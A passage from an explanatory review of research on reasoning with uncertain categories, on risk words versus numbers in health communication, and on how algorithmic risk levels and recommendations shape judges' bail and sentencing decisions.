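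Telling people the odds did surprisingly little to make them use both categories. Murphy and colleagues told one group, for instance, that a figure was 67% likely to be one child's work and 33% likely to be another's. This group used both categories in 32% of answers, compared with 47% for a group that had to work out the most likely child from the drawings, although the difference could have been due to chance. Ross and Murphy had earlier found in *Category-based predictions* that people kept to one category even when the story emphasised the uncertainty.

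Making people work out the odds themselves did help. Participants who wrote down a probability for every child used both categories in 69% of answers, compared with 34% for those who rated only the most likely child. Murphy and colleagues suggest that working out a category's probability keeps that category in mind for the next step. Asking only about the less likely child backfired, because many people then ignored the other child. The share of answers based on the less likely child alone rose from 7% to 57%.

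Tables of percentages also change people's answers. The first experiments with them used foods. In *Induction with cross-classified categories* (1999), Murphy and Ross told people invented facts, such as that 75% of breads are prone to a certain mould, and asked how likely a bagel was to have it. Because a bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food, facts about both categories were relevant. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014) reports that people used both categories about 59% of the time in one of these experiments, where they pressed buttons to reveal the information.

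In that later paper, participants used tables to make decisions. In one story, a professor is choosing a book for a student but can't remember whether the student studies science or business. Participants saw the odds for each subject and the share of students in that subject who find each book useful. The last column, which they did not see, gives the correct overall chance that the student will find the book useful.

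| | Science student (65% likely) | Business student (35% likely) | Overall chance of being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith book | 65% | 3% | 43% |
| Jones book | 41% | 78% | 54% |

The Jones book is the better choice overall, but the Smith book looks better to anyone who assumes the student studies science. In stories like this, people chose the better option overall 56% of the time. In a second pair of experiments, which added a third option, they did so 70% of the time.

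These figures overstate how well people reasoned. Some stories made the likelier category 90% to 95% certain, which made the equivalent of the Smith book the right choice. People still chose the compromise option 24% of the time in the first experiment and 34% of the time in the second pair, where they had to state the odds correctly before deciding. They seem to have averaged whatever numbers were on the screen. Subtracting these mistakes leaves an estimated 25% to 40% of choices that weighed the categories properly, not much more than with the drawings. The paper suggests leaving information about very unlikely categories out of such displays.

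The tables gave the odds of each category and what would follow if it were the true one, whereas people in the "67% and 33%" experiment received only the odds and had to work out the rest from the drawings. Johnson and colleagues also found that people could do the calculation when they had every probability it required. So a doctor who sees "30% chance of a nodule" might still reason as if there were none, unless the doctor also sees the consequences of sending the patient home with and without a nodule.

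Expertise may help too. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which experts were less prone to focus on one category, though only within their own field. That is some reason to expect a radiologist to reason better than a student reading about Betty. But doctors also make this error, which is known in medicine as "diagnosis momentum". A possible diagnosis gradually becomes a definite one, and doctors stop considering the others.

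### Features instead of categories

Some psychologists argue that people in these experiments often don't use the categories at all. Someone predicting the pattern of a new square could choose the most common pattern among all the squares on the page, ignoring who drew them. In *Speeded induction under uncertainty* (2010), people making rapid predictions tended to rely on how often features occurred together, regardless of category. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge an Australian experiment in which 98% of predictions matched this strategy, and they couldn't explain why their own results were so different. When they let people choose between explanations, people chose the one that ignored the categories only 4 times out of 40.

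The rival explanation works best when people can see the individual cases. Betty's story has no squares to count, and Chen, Ross and Murphy, in *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, note that studies with everyday categories of this kind also found people reasoning from one category. The stories are a closer comparison for a bare label, because a doctor who receives only the word "negative", without the X-ray, can't compare the image's features with those of earlier patients.

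Researchers also disagree about how badly people reason from uncertain categories. The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1991 that people weight categories by their probabilities, as in the infection example. Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) argue that the evidence against Anderson's model came from tasks that didn't fit its assumption that features are unrelated within a category. In their own experiments, the model predicted people's performance well. Lewandowsky explains in *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* that people still committed to one category for each case, but their choice of category followed the probabilities.

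Someone who did exactly this with 100 of the infected patients would predict a 90% chance of recovery for 65 of them and 20% for the other 35. The average prediction would be 65.5%, which is correct, so a hospital that checked only the average would not notice that the prediction for every patient was wrong.

Eye movements provide the best evidence that people can combine categories without trying to. Chen and colleagues taught students four categories of moving shapes. A square had a 67% chance of belonging to a category in which half the squares moved towards 1 o'clock and half towards 5 o'clock. Otherwise it belonged to a second category. For some of the students, every square in that second category moved towards 1 o'clock. The students then watched each shape disappear behind a ring and reported whether its stripes had changed when it came out. Nobody asked them where it would reappear,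 but looking near the right place made the task easier.

If the students had considered only the likelier category, their gaze should have averaged 3 o'clock, midway between the two directions. It shifted by an average of 7.5 degrees towards the direction that the second category favoured, and 21 of the 24 students shifted that way. In earlier experiments with the same categories, people who stated their predictions aloud had not combined the categories.

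The researchers then asked the students to name the category each shape most likely belonged to before it moved. When they named the likelier category, the shift fell to 1 degree, indistinguishable from zero. When they named the other one, it was 13 degrees, about what that category alone would produce. This difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence is weaker than the averages alone would indicate. Still, it suggests that naming a category is itself a cause of the error. However, the students chose the categories themselves rather than receiving labels from a machine.

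### Differences across a labelled boundary

A label can also affect how people judge the quantity it is based on. In 1963 Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. For some participants, the four shorter lines were labeled A and the four longer ones B. These participants exaggerated the difference between the longest A and the shortest B, compared with people who saw no letters or letters assigned at random. There was weaker evidence that the labels also made lines within a group seem more alike.

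Corneille and colleagues replicated the exaggeration in 2002 with Belgian and American participants, who estimated lengths in centimetres or inches. It was stronger when people used the less familiar unit. Many users of a program that scores X-rays from 1 to 100 will be unfamiliar with its units, so scores of 49 and 51 might seem further apart once one is labelled "negative" and the other "positive", even with both numbers on the screen. This is an extrapolation from line lengths, and the lines were labelled with neutral letters, which lack the evaluation that words such as "high risk" add to a number.

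## Risk words and risk numbers in health communication

Words such as "positive" and "abnormal" imply that a result is good or bad, which the letters A and B in the line experiment did not. Health communication researchers have tested the effects of adding such a word to a number or replacing the number with it. Most participants were members of the public who imagined receiving a test result or a prescription, and the words did not come from an AI.

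### "Positive" and "negative" at the same risk

Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and colleagues (2007), in *Does labeling prenatal screening test results as negative or positive*, asked 1,688 women to imagine that they were pregnant and had taken a screening test for chromosomal problems in the fetus. The researchers told some women that their risk before the test was high (12.5 in 1,000) and others that it was low (2 in 1,000). After the test, every woman received the same estimate of 5 in 1,000.

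Some women saw only that number. Others also saw a word that depended on whether their risk had gone up or down. Women who had started at 2 in 1,000 saw "positive" or "abnormal", and those who had started at 12.5 in 1,000 saw "negative" or "normal". The women then rated their interest in amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. It shows with certainty whether the fetus has a genetic problem, but it can cause a miscarriage. *Adding Qualitative Labels to Test Results Can Create Diagnostic Momentum*, an earlier conference abstract by Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2006), gives the results for each word.

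| What the woman saw | Interested in amniocentesis |
|---|---|
| "5 in 1,000" only | 51% and 47% in the two risk groups |
| "5 in 1,000" and "positive" | 58% |
| "5 in 1,000" and "abnormal" | 56% |
| "5 in 1,000" and "negative" | 37% |
| "5 in 1,000" and "normal" | 37% |

The starting risk made no significant difference to women's interest when there was no label, but with a label, interest differed by about 20 percentage points between women who had the same current risk. The labels added no information, because the women already knew their old and new risks. The women were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should also have felt much the same about miscarriage and genetic problems. At least one group was therefore responding to something other than its current risk.

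The experiment can't show which group chose better, because that depends on how a woman weighs a miscarriage against an undetected genetic problem. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, also find it unclear whether the changes were appropriate and advise great care with such labels. Zikmund-Fisher and his co-authors left open whether doctors would react as the women did.

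Clinics usually call a result "positive" when the risk is above a cut-off, whether or not the risk has risen. Israel's standard threshold for Down's syndrome is 1 in 380, according to *Benefit versus risk of chromosomal microarray analysis performed in pregnancies*. A risk of 5 in 1,000 (1 in 200) would therefore be positive there, whatever the woman's starting risk. But clinics can still label the same risk differently. *Missed Down Syndrome Cases after First Trimester False-Negative Screening* describes a screening system in which the cut-off used to depend on the software that calculated the risk.

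The 2007 experiment was large and randomised, but it is only one experiment. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review in the Making Numbers Meaningful series, graded research published up to 2020 on presenting health probabilities to patients and the public. It rated the labelling result as highly credible, but the evidence that such labels amplify reactions to a number as weak. A "strong" rating requires several credible findings that agree, whatever the size of the effect.

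### Words without numbers

European rules for drug leaflets define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one as affecting between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins to lower their cholesterol estimated the chance of a side effect from either the word or the equivalent number.

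| Term | Official meaning | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" estimated the chance at 180 times the highest value the word officially covers. Giving patients a number instead greatly reduced the error, but their estimate of 2.1% was still more than 20 times too high.

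These averages also hide disagreement among readers. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins cite research in which "common" meant 50% to one person and 25% to another. If both would refuse a drug that gave more than 30% of patients a headache, the first would turn down a drug with "common" headaches and the second would take it, though the actual figure might be 7%. President Kennedy had the same difficulty with "a fair chance of success". A regulator's definition doesn't solve the problem if patients never see it or forget it.

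Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the European terms make side effects seem more likely or more worrying than the corresponding numbers do. They drew on twelve findings, each a comparison of formats on one outcome, so a single study can supply several. The direction of the effect is harder to predict for other words. In one experiment, verbal descriptions made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. Two other findings showed no difference between words and numbers. Risk words therefore won't always frighten people, and a word for a high probability might reassure them too much.

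The errors affect what people say they would do. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of experiments on side effects, combined five comparisons (780 observations). People who received numbers rated themselves more likely to take the drug, or keep taking it, than people who received words. The average difference was 1.45 points on the rating scale for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. Some patients are right to refuse a drug, so greater willingness is not in itself a benefit, but a patient who refuses because "common" sounded like 34% has misjudged the risk.

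A word can leave out information even when everyone agrees on its definition. A newer prenatal test analyses fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood and produces a Z-score, which measures how far the sample is from the normal result. *NIPTRIC*, a paper on an online tool for interpreting these tests, gives the chance of Down's syndrome after a positive result. That chance depends on both the woman's risk before the test and her Z-score.

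| Risk before the test | Positive with a Z-score of 3 | Positive with a Z-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 1% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 76% |

All six results are "positive", just as "abnormal" covered women with different risks in the CA125 example. In their recommendations on prenatal screening, *Cribado y diagnóstico prenatal de anomalías genéticas*, Spanish medical societies say that a laboratory that reports "high risk" should add the positive predictive value, and one that reports a numerical risk should add the threshold between high and low.

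### The word beside the number

Printing both the risk word and the number seems an obvious remedy, and one experiment on drug side effects supports it. In *Presenting Numeric Information with Percentages and Descriptive Risk Labels*, Sinayev, Peters and colleagues (2015) asked 368 American adults to consider an imaginary cholesterol drug. Each participant saw the chances of its side effects in one of four formats: percentages, frequencies such as "5 in 100", percentages with risk labels, or frequencies with risk labels. Participants then looked up these chances in a table and rated their willingness to take the drug.

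People who saw percentages with labels had substantially better comprehension, giving correct answers 95% of the time, compared with an average of 81% for the other three formats. They were only slightly more willing to take the drug, averaging 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.95.

The benefit came from combining a label with a percentage. Labels alone don't explain it, because the comparison group, which averaged 81%, included people who saw labels with frequencies. The comprehension test was fairly narrow, since reading a figure correctly from a table doesn't require judging what it implies. Every format included numbers, so the experiment doesn't support using labels by themselves. The participants were older, better educated and richer than the average American, so the results are harder to generalise.

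Other research on combining words with numbers is inconsistent. Ancker and colleagues found only three usable results on how the combination affects perceptions and feelings, which they judged insufficient for any conclusion. In one experiment, adding a word to a number such as "1 in 20" made the risk seem higher without making people more worried. In another, adding a probability in words or numbers to genetic test results labelled "screen negative" did not change recipients' anxiety.

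Current advice nevertheless favours giving both the risk word and the number. *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* (Okahata, 2025) summarises recommendations for doctors that Ellen Peters, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, published with two physicians that year. Their model sentence is "Headache is a common side effect and occurs in 7 percent of people." The number corrects readers who would have taken "common" to mean 34%. Peters plans to test which of the team's five recommended strategies works best.

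A risk word can still affect people's judgment when the number appears beside it. The women in the prenatal experiment saw the exact figure, but the word "positive" or "negative" still changed their interest in amniocentesis. People may learn from the figure how large a risk is and still find it more or less alarming because of the word.

### Readers who have trouble with numbers

The best argument for evaluative labels is that many people have trouble interpreting a number on its own. In a 2003 survey of more than 19,000 American adults, which Peters and colleagues (2014) describe, 22% had less than basic number skills. In another survey, 17% could not work out how many of 1,000 people would get a disease if the chance was 10%. Only 24% could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage.

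Even people who can do the arithmetic may not know whether the result is good or bad. A patient may understand that 85% of a hospital's patients were satisfied without knowing whether that is good for a hospital. Psychologists call a figure "evaluable" if people can easily judge how good or bad it is. People can usually judge a price this way but often can't judge a measure of medical quality, so they may choose a health plan by price and neglect the quality of care.

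In *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008) tested evaluative labels in four studies. They gave students, working-age adults and elderly people numerical ratings of hospitals or health plans. Half saw only the numbers, and the others also saw labels such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". In the version published in 2009, lines on a graph also marked the boundaries between these categories.

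People gave the quality figures more weight when the figures had labels. Among people with weaker number skills, the labels also reduced the influence of mood. A good mood may lead someone to rate a hospital too highly, and people who couldn't interpret the ratings seem to have relied more on their mood. The labels affected judgements more among less numerate people.

In follow-up studies, Peters and colleagues reported that people who saw labels still processed the numbers, which complicates the concern that readers who see a category will ignore everything else. The labels seem to have worked by giving people a feeling about how good or bad each figure was. Measures of memory and reaction time gave less support to the idea that labels simply reduced the effort required. Sinayev's experiment offers some further support for labels, because people's willingness to take the drug depended less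 on their age and number skills when labels were present.

None of this justifies withholding the number from people who find numbers difficult. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, a study of Australian drug leaflets, found that many consumers could not make sense of numerical risks, and that more preferred leaflets without numbers than with them. But Peters and her co-authors cite an experiment in which numbers made both more and less numerate people less likely to overestimate side effects. In the meta-analysis of side-effect experiments, people were also more satisfied with numbers than with words. Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence about which format patients prefer, so designers can't rely on preference to choose one.

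Labels can also direct attention to the wrong thing. In an experiment on choosing hospitals, people picked a high-quality hospital more often when symbols marked only the most important measure than when symbols marked every measure. The difference was largest among less numerate people. Peters and colleagues warn that highlighting unimportant information may make these people's choices worse.

Category boundaries also affect choices. *Categorization of Continuous Attributes* reports that people perceive larger differences between values on opposite sides of a boundary, as they did with the labelled lines. They favoured options whose attributes all fell into the better categories. This happened even when the researchers hinted that the categories carried little information, and when people had an incentive to decide carefully. Giving a figure more weight is therefore an improvement only if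 the boundaries are in sensible places.

Some labels have no measurable effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch government's public dashboard showed the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. In *“R” you getting this?*, Vromans, Bol and colleagues (2024) showed 1,168 Dutch adults a reproduction number of 1.38, with or without a coloured scale that was green up to 1, orange from 1 to 1.1 and red above that. The scale did not affect how well people understood the number or how they evaluated it.

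The study tested understanding by asking participants how many people 100 infected people would infect. The answer is 138, and a red bar doesn't help anyone calculate it. It is more surprising that the colours didn't change how participants felt about the number. Perhaps many of them already knew by October 2020 that anything above 1 was bad, in which case they would have learned little from the scale.

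### A high risk and a low risk together

Drug leaflets and test reports usually list several risks, so readers have to combine them. Mourali and Yang, in *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, found that people can combine them incorrectly. In their first experiment, 295 Americans judged a drug. One group read that it had a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps. Another group read that it had the same chance of causing cramps and a 1% chance of causing blurred vision.

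The second drug has to be at least as risky, because it has every side effect of the first and one more. If the two side effects are independent, the chance of having at least one of them is

1 − 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.307

or 30.7%, compared with 30% for cramps alone. Yet people judged the drug with both side effects to be less risky.

Mourali and Yang's explanation is that people convert each number into a rough category and then average the categories. Suppose someone gives a "high" risk 8 points out of 10 and a "low" risk 2 points. The drug that causes only cramps gets 8, and the drug with both side effects gets 5, the average of 8 and 2, so the added side effect makes the second drug seem safer. The researchers expect this to happen less when one side effect already seems too risky to accept.

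The participants in this experiment saw risks as numbers rather than words and apparently formed the categories themselves, so printing a percentage doesn't guarantee that readers will reason with it. Printing "high risk" and "low risk" would presumably make averaging even easier. Similarly, a patient whose scan report lists one positive finding and seven negative ones might worry less than a patient whose report lists only the positive finding. This extrapolates from consumers judging drugs, and a radiologist would probably not make the same mistake.

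In a later experiment with 664 people, Mourali and Yang compared showing risks as numbers with showing them in two kinds of bar graph, one of which emphasised that risks add up. They conclude that stacking the risks in a single bar helps to correct the error.

### From perceptions to behaviour

Researchers know much more about how wording changes patients' perception of a risk than about how it changes what patients do. Ancker and colleagues collected 282 findings on perceptions and feelings about single probabilities but only 67 on behaviour or intentions, and most of those 67 relied on people's own reports. Many studies measured people's immediate reaction to a message and did not follow them long enough to see what they did.

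The evidence that words affect intentions more than numbers do is stronger than the review's abstract suggests. The abstract names three techniques with moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions, and using words in place of numbers is not among them. But the body of the review rates the evidence for words affecting intentions more as strong, because eight of ten findings showed it. Several of the ten tested the European terms for fairly small chances of side effects. The review cautions that the result may not extend to other terms or higher probabilities, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a label such as "high risk".

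There is even less evidence on whether words help people understand risks. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 218 findings on how well people find, remember, compare and categorise probabilities and calculate with them, but only six compared words with numbers. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 205 findings on how people respond to differences between probabilities, such as the benefit of a treatment, and only two made that comparison. Neither of the two reviews that cover trust includes a finding on whether people trust words or numbers more, though Okahata reports that people in Peters's studies trusted messages more when they contained data.

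One clinic in the American Midwest gave pregnant women their risk based on age, their revised risk after screening and their options, without calling any result "positive" or "negative". According to *The Utilization and Choices of Aneuploidy Screening in a Midwestern Population*, 80% of the women declined further testing, including almost half of those who had planned a second stage of screening. The paper credits this way of reporting with communicating risk clearly and with little bias. But no comparison group received the labels, so the study can't show how many women would have declined anyway.

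## Risk levels, recommendations and blame

Courts record judges' decisions, so research on bail can study what judges did as well as what people say they would do. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial or must first post bail, which is money held as a guarantee of returning to court. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man in Kentucky who could not pay $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Defendants jailed before trial are also more likely to plead guilty.

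### One point on a checklist

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013 (an appendix table lists 142,466). The state's risk tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant. A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, answered the questions and added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a prior misdemeanour conviction added 2, and having no verified means of support added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 were "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high".

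The officer then phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge decided within a few minutes, and could hear the risk level but not the score. For example, a defendant with no verified local address (2 points), no verified means of support (1) and a prior misdemeanour conviction (2) scored 5, which was "low". If the defendant had also missed court once over a traffic offence, the score was 6 and the judge heard "moderate".

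Albright reconstructed the scores from court records and looked for sudden changes in judges' decisions at the cut-offs. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the trend on each side of a cut-off and measures the gap between the two trends at that point. Defendants just above and just below a cut-off should be nearly alike, so a gap suggests that judges are reacting to something that changes there.

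From June 2011, defendants just on the "low" side of the low-moderate line were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail (release without having to post money) than those just on the "moderate" side. Before then, the gap was 7.9 points.

### A reasonable response to a coarse label

A judge who reasoned perfectly could produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the judges were overconfident in the labels. Suppose 10% of all "low" defendants and 20% of all "moderate" ones miss court or are rearrested, while the rate is 14% among those who score 5 and 15% among those who score 6. A judge who releases anyone with a risk below 16% would release both borderline defendants after hearing their scores. If the judge hears only the levels, the best available estimates are 10% and 20%, so the judge releases the defendant who scored 5 and requires the one who scored 6 to post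 money.

The gap is therefore evidence that coarse reporting affects people near a cut-off, who can lose their freedom over one point. It doesn't show that judges treated the levels as more certain or more informative than they were. To test that, a researcher could give judges both the score and the level. A large gap between scores of 5 and 6 would then be much harder to defend, because the level would add no information to the score.

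The Kentucky judges didn't rely on the levels alone. Among "low" defendants, lenient bail became less common as the score rose from 0 to 5, although the judges never heard the scores. Among "moderate" defendants, it hardly varied with the score. Albright thinks this is probably because judges could easily recognise people with little or no criminal history, but had more trouble telling a defendant who scored 6 from one who scored 13.

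Part of the gap may also come from the checklist's weights. Because a pending case adds 7 points, nobody with a score of 6 or less has one, while many people with slightly higher scores do. Judges may well set money bail because of the pending case itself. A trend estimated from all the scores above the line could then exaggerate the effect of the word "moderate".

Similar but less detailed evidence exists for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Albright cites a 2018 paper by the economist Bo Cowgill as showing that sudden changes in risk labels affect criminal proceedings. Cowgill used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes the result as a "non-trivial effect" at the points where the score class changes.

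Barenstein also found a serious error in ProPublica's data and asked whether it affects Cowgill's result. In its files for studying reoffending within two years, ProPublica dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 unless they had reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in one file and raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error could matter for a study of detention, because people in jail have less opportunity to reoffend and are therefore less likely to be in the file. The Kentucky study is better evidence on cut-offs, and can also separate the effect of a level from the effect of a recommendation.

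### The recommendation of June 2011

On 8 June 2011, a Kentucky law began to recommend release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist and its cut-offs stayed the same, so the recommendation gave a judge who already knew a defendant's risk level no new information about that risk.

The legislature was asking judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4 rather than below 14, and could have used the same predictions.

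Albright compared the gaps in lenient bail at both cut-offs before and after the law, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Before the law, judges already heard a different risk level for defendants just above the moderate-high line than for those just below it. The defendants also differed, since about 60% of those just above the line had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 40% of those just below. These two differences produced the gap of 6.5 points. After the law, defendants just below the line also had a recommendation in their favour, and the gap grew to 12.7 points. If nothing else changed, the recommendation accounts for the additional 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase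 of about 40%.

But the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the level before, part of the 6.2 points would be a delayed effect of it. Albright estimated how often judges had used the level before the law by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap after it (7.9/9.9), which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases.

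The level's effect at the moderate-high line is then at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. In the 20% of cases where judges had not used levels before, the new requirement could account for up to 0.20 × 8.1 = 1.6 of the 6.2 points. So the recommendation itself added 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for defendants near the line.

The 80% is the weak point in this calculation. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed the checklist's weights in March 2011, and the difference of 2.0 points is not statistically significant. The checklist's treatment of pending cases could also make the 80% too high. If pending cases accounted for 4 points of the low-moderate gap in both periods, judges would have been using levels in only 3.9/5.9, or 66%, of cases. The lower bound on the recommendation's effect would then fall from 4.6 points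 to 2.9.

The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright removed those offences from the data. Another check used only people charged with misdemeanours who had scored 0, because a judge can easily see that they are low risk without the label. Compared with high-risk defendants, their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 points from a base of 66%, while the rate across all low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 points from 31%. Even if the 30% to 40% estimate is too precise, it seems hard to dispute that the recommendation had an effect.

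### Sharing the blame

Albright argues that judges followed the recommendations, which told them nothing new about the defendant, because they reduced the blame a judge could face for a mistaken release. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who worries about public anger will therefore set money bail too often. After the law took effect, a judge who released the wrong person could point out that the legislature had recommended it.

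In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

D × K < m × V

where D is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, K is the judge's cost of jailing someone, m is the chance of misconduct after release, and V is the cost of being seen to have released the wrong person. Suppose D is 0.6, K is 1 and V is 4. The judge then sets money bail when m is above 15%. If the recommendation halves V to 2, the cut-off rises to 30%. A defendant with a 20% risk now goes home, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

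Albright cites two anecdotes that fit the model. Some New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist felt the opposite pressure and wondered how anyone could release a person whom an algorithm had rated high risk.

Albright's test rules out the idea that recommendations work only by conveying predictions, but it does not directly measure blame. The recommendation was part of a state law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy. Following it also meant they didn't have to give a reason, though this spared them little effort, since a few words such as "flight risk" were enough to override it. A software company's recommendation would have less authority than a law, so it might have a smaller effect.

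Recommendations have changed decisions in other settings. Albright describes a study of sentencing guidelines in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and these errors affected the sentences judges gave. When US immigration authorities stopped recommending release for some detainees, release rates fell by 50%. But the risk predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the change in recommendations.

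### When advice makes decisions worse

In Kentucky, sharing the blame may have corrected an existing bias towards jail. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses the harm that sharing blame can do. In its model, someone chooses between a safe and a risky action, and suffers an extra personal loss after making a mistake against the software's advice. The earlier result that a recommendation can be as good as a score assumed that the advice doesn't change how much the receiver loses from a mistake.

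For the doctor deciding whether to order a scan, the best cut-off was C/(C + M), where C is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Let B be the additional blame for missing a nodule after the program recommended a scan. The doctor's cut-off then falls to

C / (C + M + B)

With C = 1, M = 9 and B = 10, the threshold for ordering a scan falls from 10% to 5%. Suppose the doctor considers the recommendation and the patient's history and puts the chance of a nodule at 7%. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 0.07 × 9 = 0.63, against 0.93 for the scan, so she should go home. But the doctor's own expected loss from sending her home, including the blame, is 0.07 × 19 = 1.33, so the doctor orders the scan.

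This doctor hasn't misunderstood the label or the probability, so statistical training would not help. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that greater blame can only increase people's adherence to advice and can never improve the average outcome. They also show that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor's own examination divides 1,000 patients into 900 with a 2% chance of a nodule and 100 with a 40% chance. Sending the first group home and scanning the second gives a total loss of 18 × 9 + 60 = 222. Now suppose a program recommends scans for a random half of the patients, and B is 50. Even if the doctor knows the program is useless, fear of overruling it lowers the cut-off for those patients to 1/60, or 1.7%, so 450 people from the first group get scans. These scans find 9 nodules and cause 441 false alarms, and the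 total loss rises to 582.

The model doesn't fit Kentucky perfectly, because it only adds a penalty for mistakes made against advice. When the advice is to release someone, the penalty applies to unnecessary detention, which the public rarely sees. Albright's explanation for the increase in lenient bail requires that following the advice reduces the blame for a visible mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that doctors may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees, but they don't include this in their equations.

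They propose that software should give a recommendation less often if people are too afraid to overrule it. They also favour a third output, "don't know", for uncertain cases. It shows users that the case is close and lets them act on other evidence without contradicting a recommendation. Replacing the recommendation with a score might not have the same effect, since a doctor may read a high score as an implicit instruction to test. They therefore suggest that software should sometimes withhold the score too in borderline cases, although this discards information.

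Their case against over-adherence depends on people having useful knowledge of their own and using it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Such judges might have made better decisions if they had been more afraid to overrule the algorithm. The doctor with a smoker's X-ray, by contrast, has useful extra information if the program has no record of smoking.

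### Elections, sentences and juries

If fear of blame makes judges follow recommendations, they should follow them more closely when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests this with judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The timing is good evidence for the blame explanation, because there is no obvious reason why risk levels would become more informative in the weeks before a vote.

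Judges can also use a risk score to defend a decision they wanted to make anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They were under pressure to process many cases, protect the public and withstand scrutiny. When judges use scores this way, a record that the decision matched the score would make the score seem more influential than it was.

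Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where a score below a cut-off triggered a recommendation to keep a nonviolent offender out of jail or prison. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Unlike the Kentucky data, these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the risk category from that of the recommendation attached to it. Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of custody, and they were often lenient with young defendants whose scores were high.

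Virginia used another tool for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences. People just above its cut-off received 34% longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for failing to release someone who would not have reoffended. The tool may instead have convinced judges that most sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying because the tool ranked offenders without giving probabilities.

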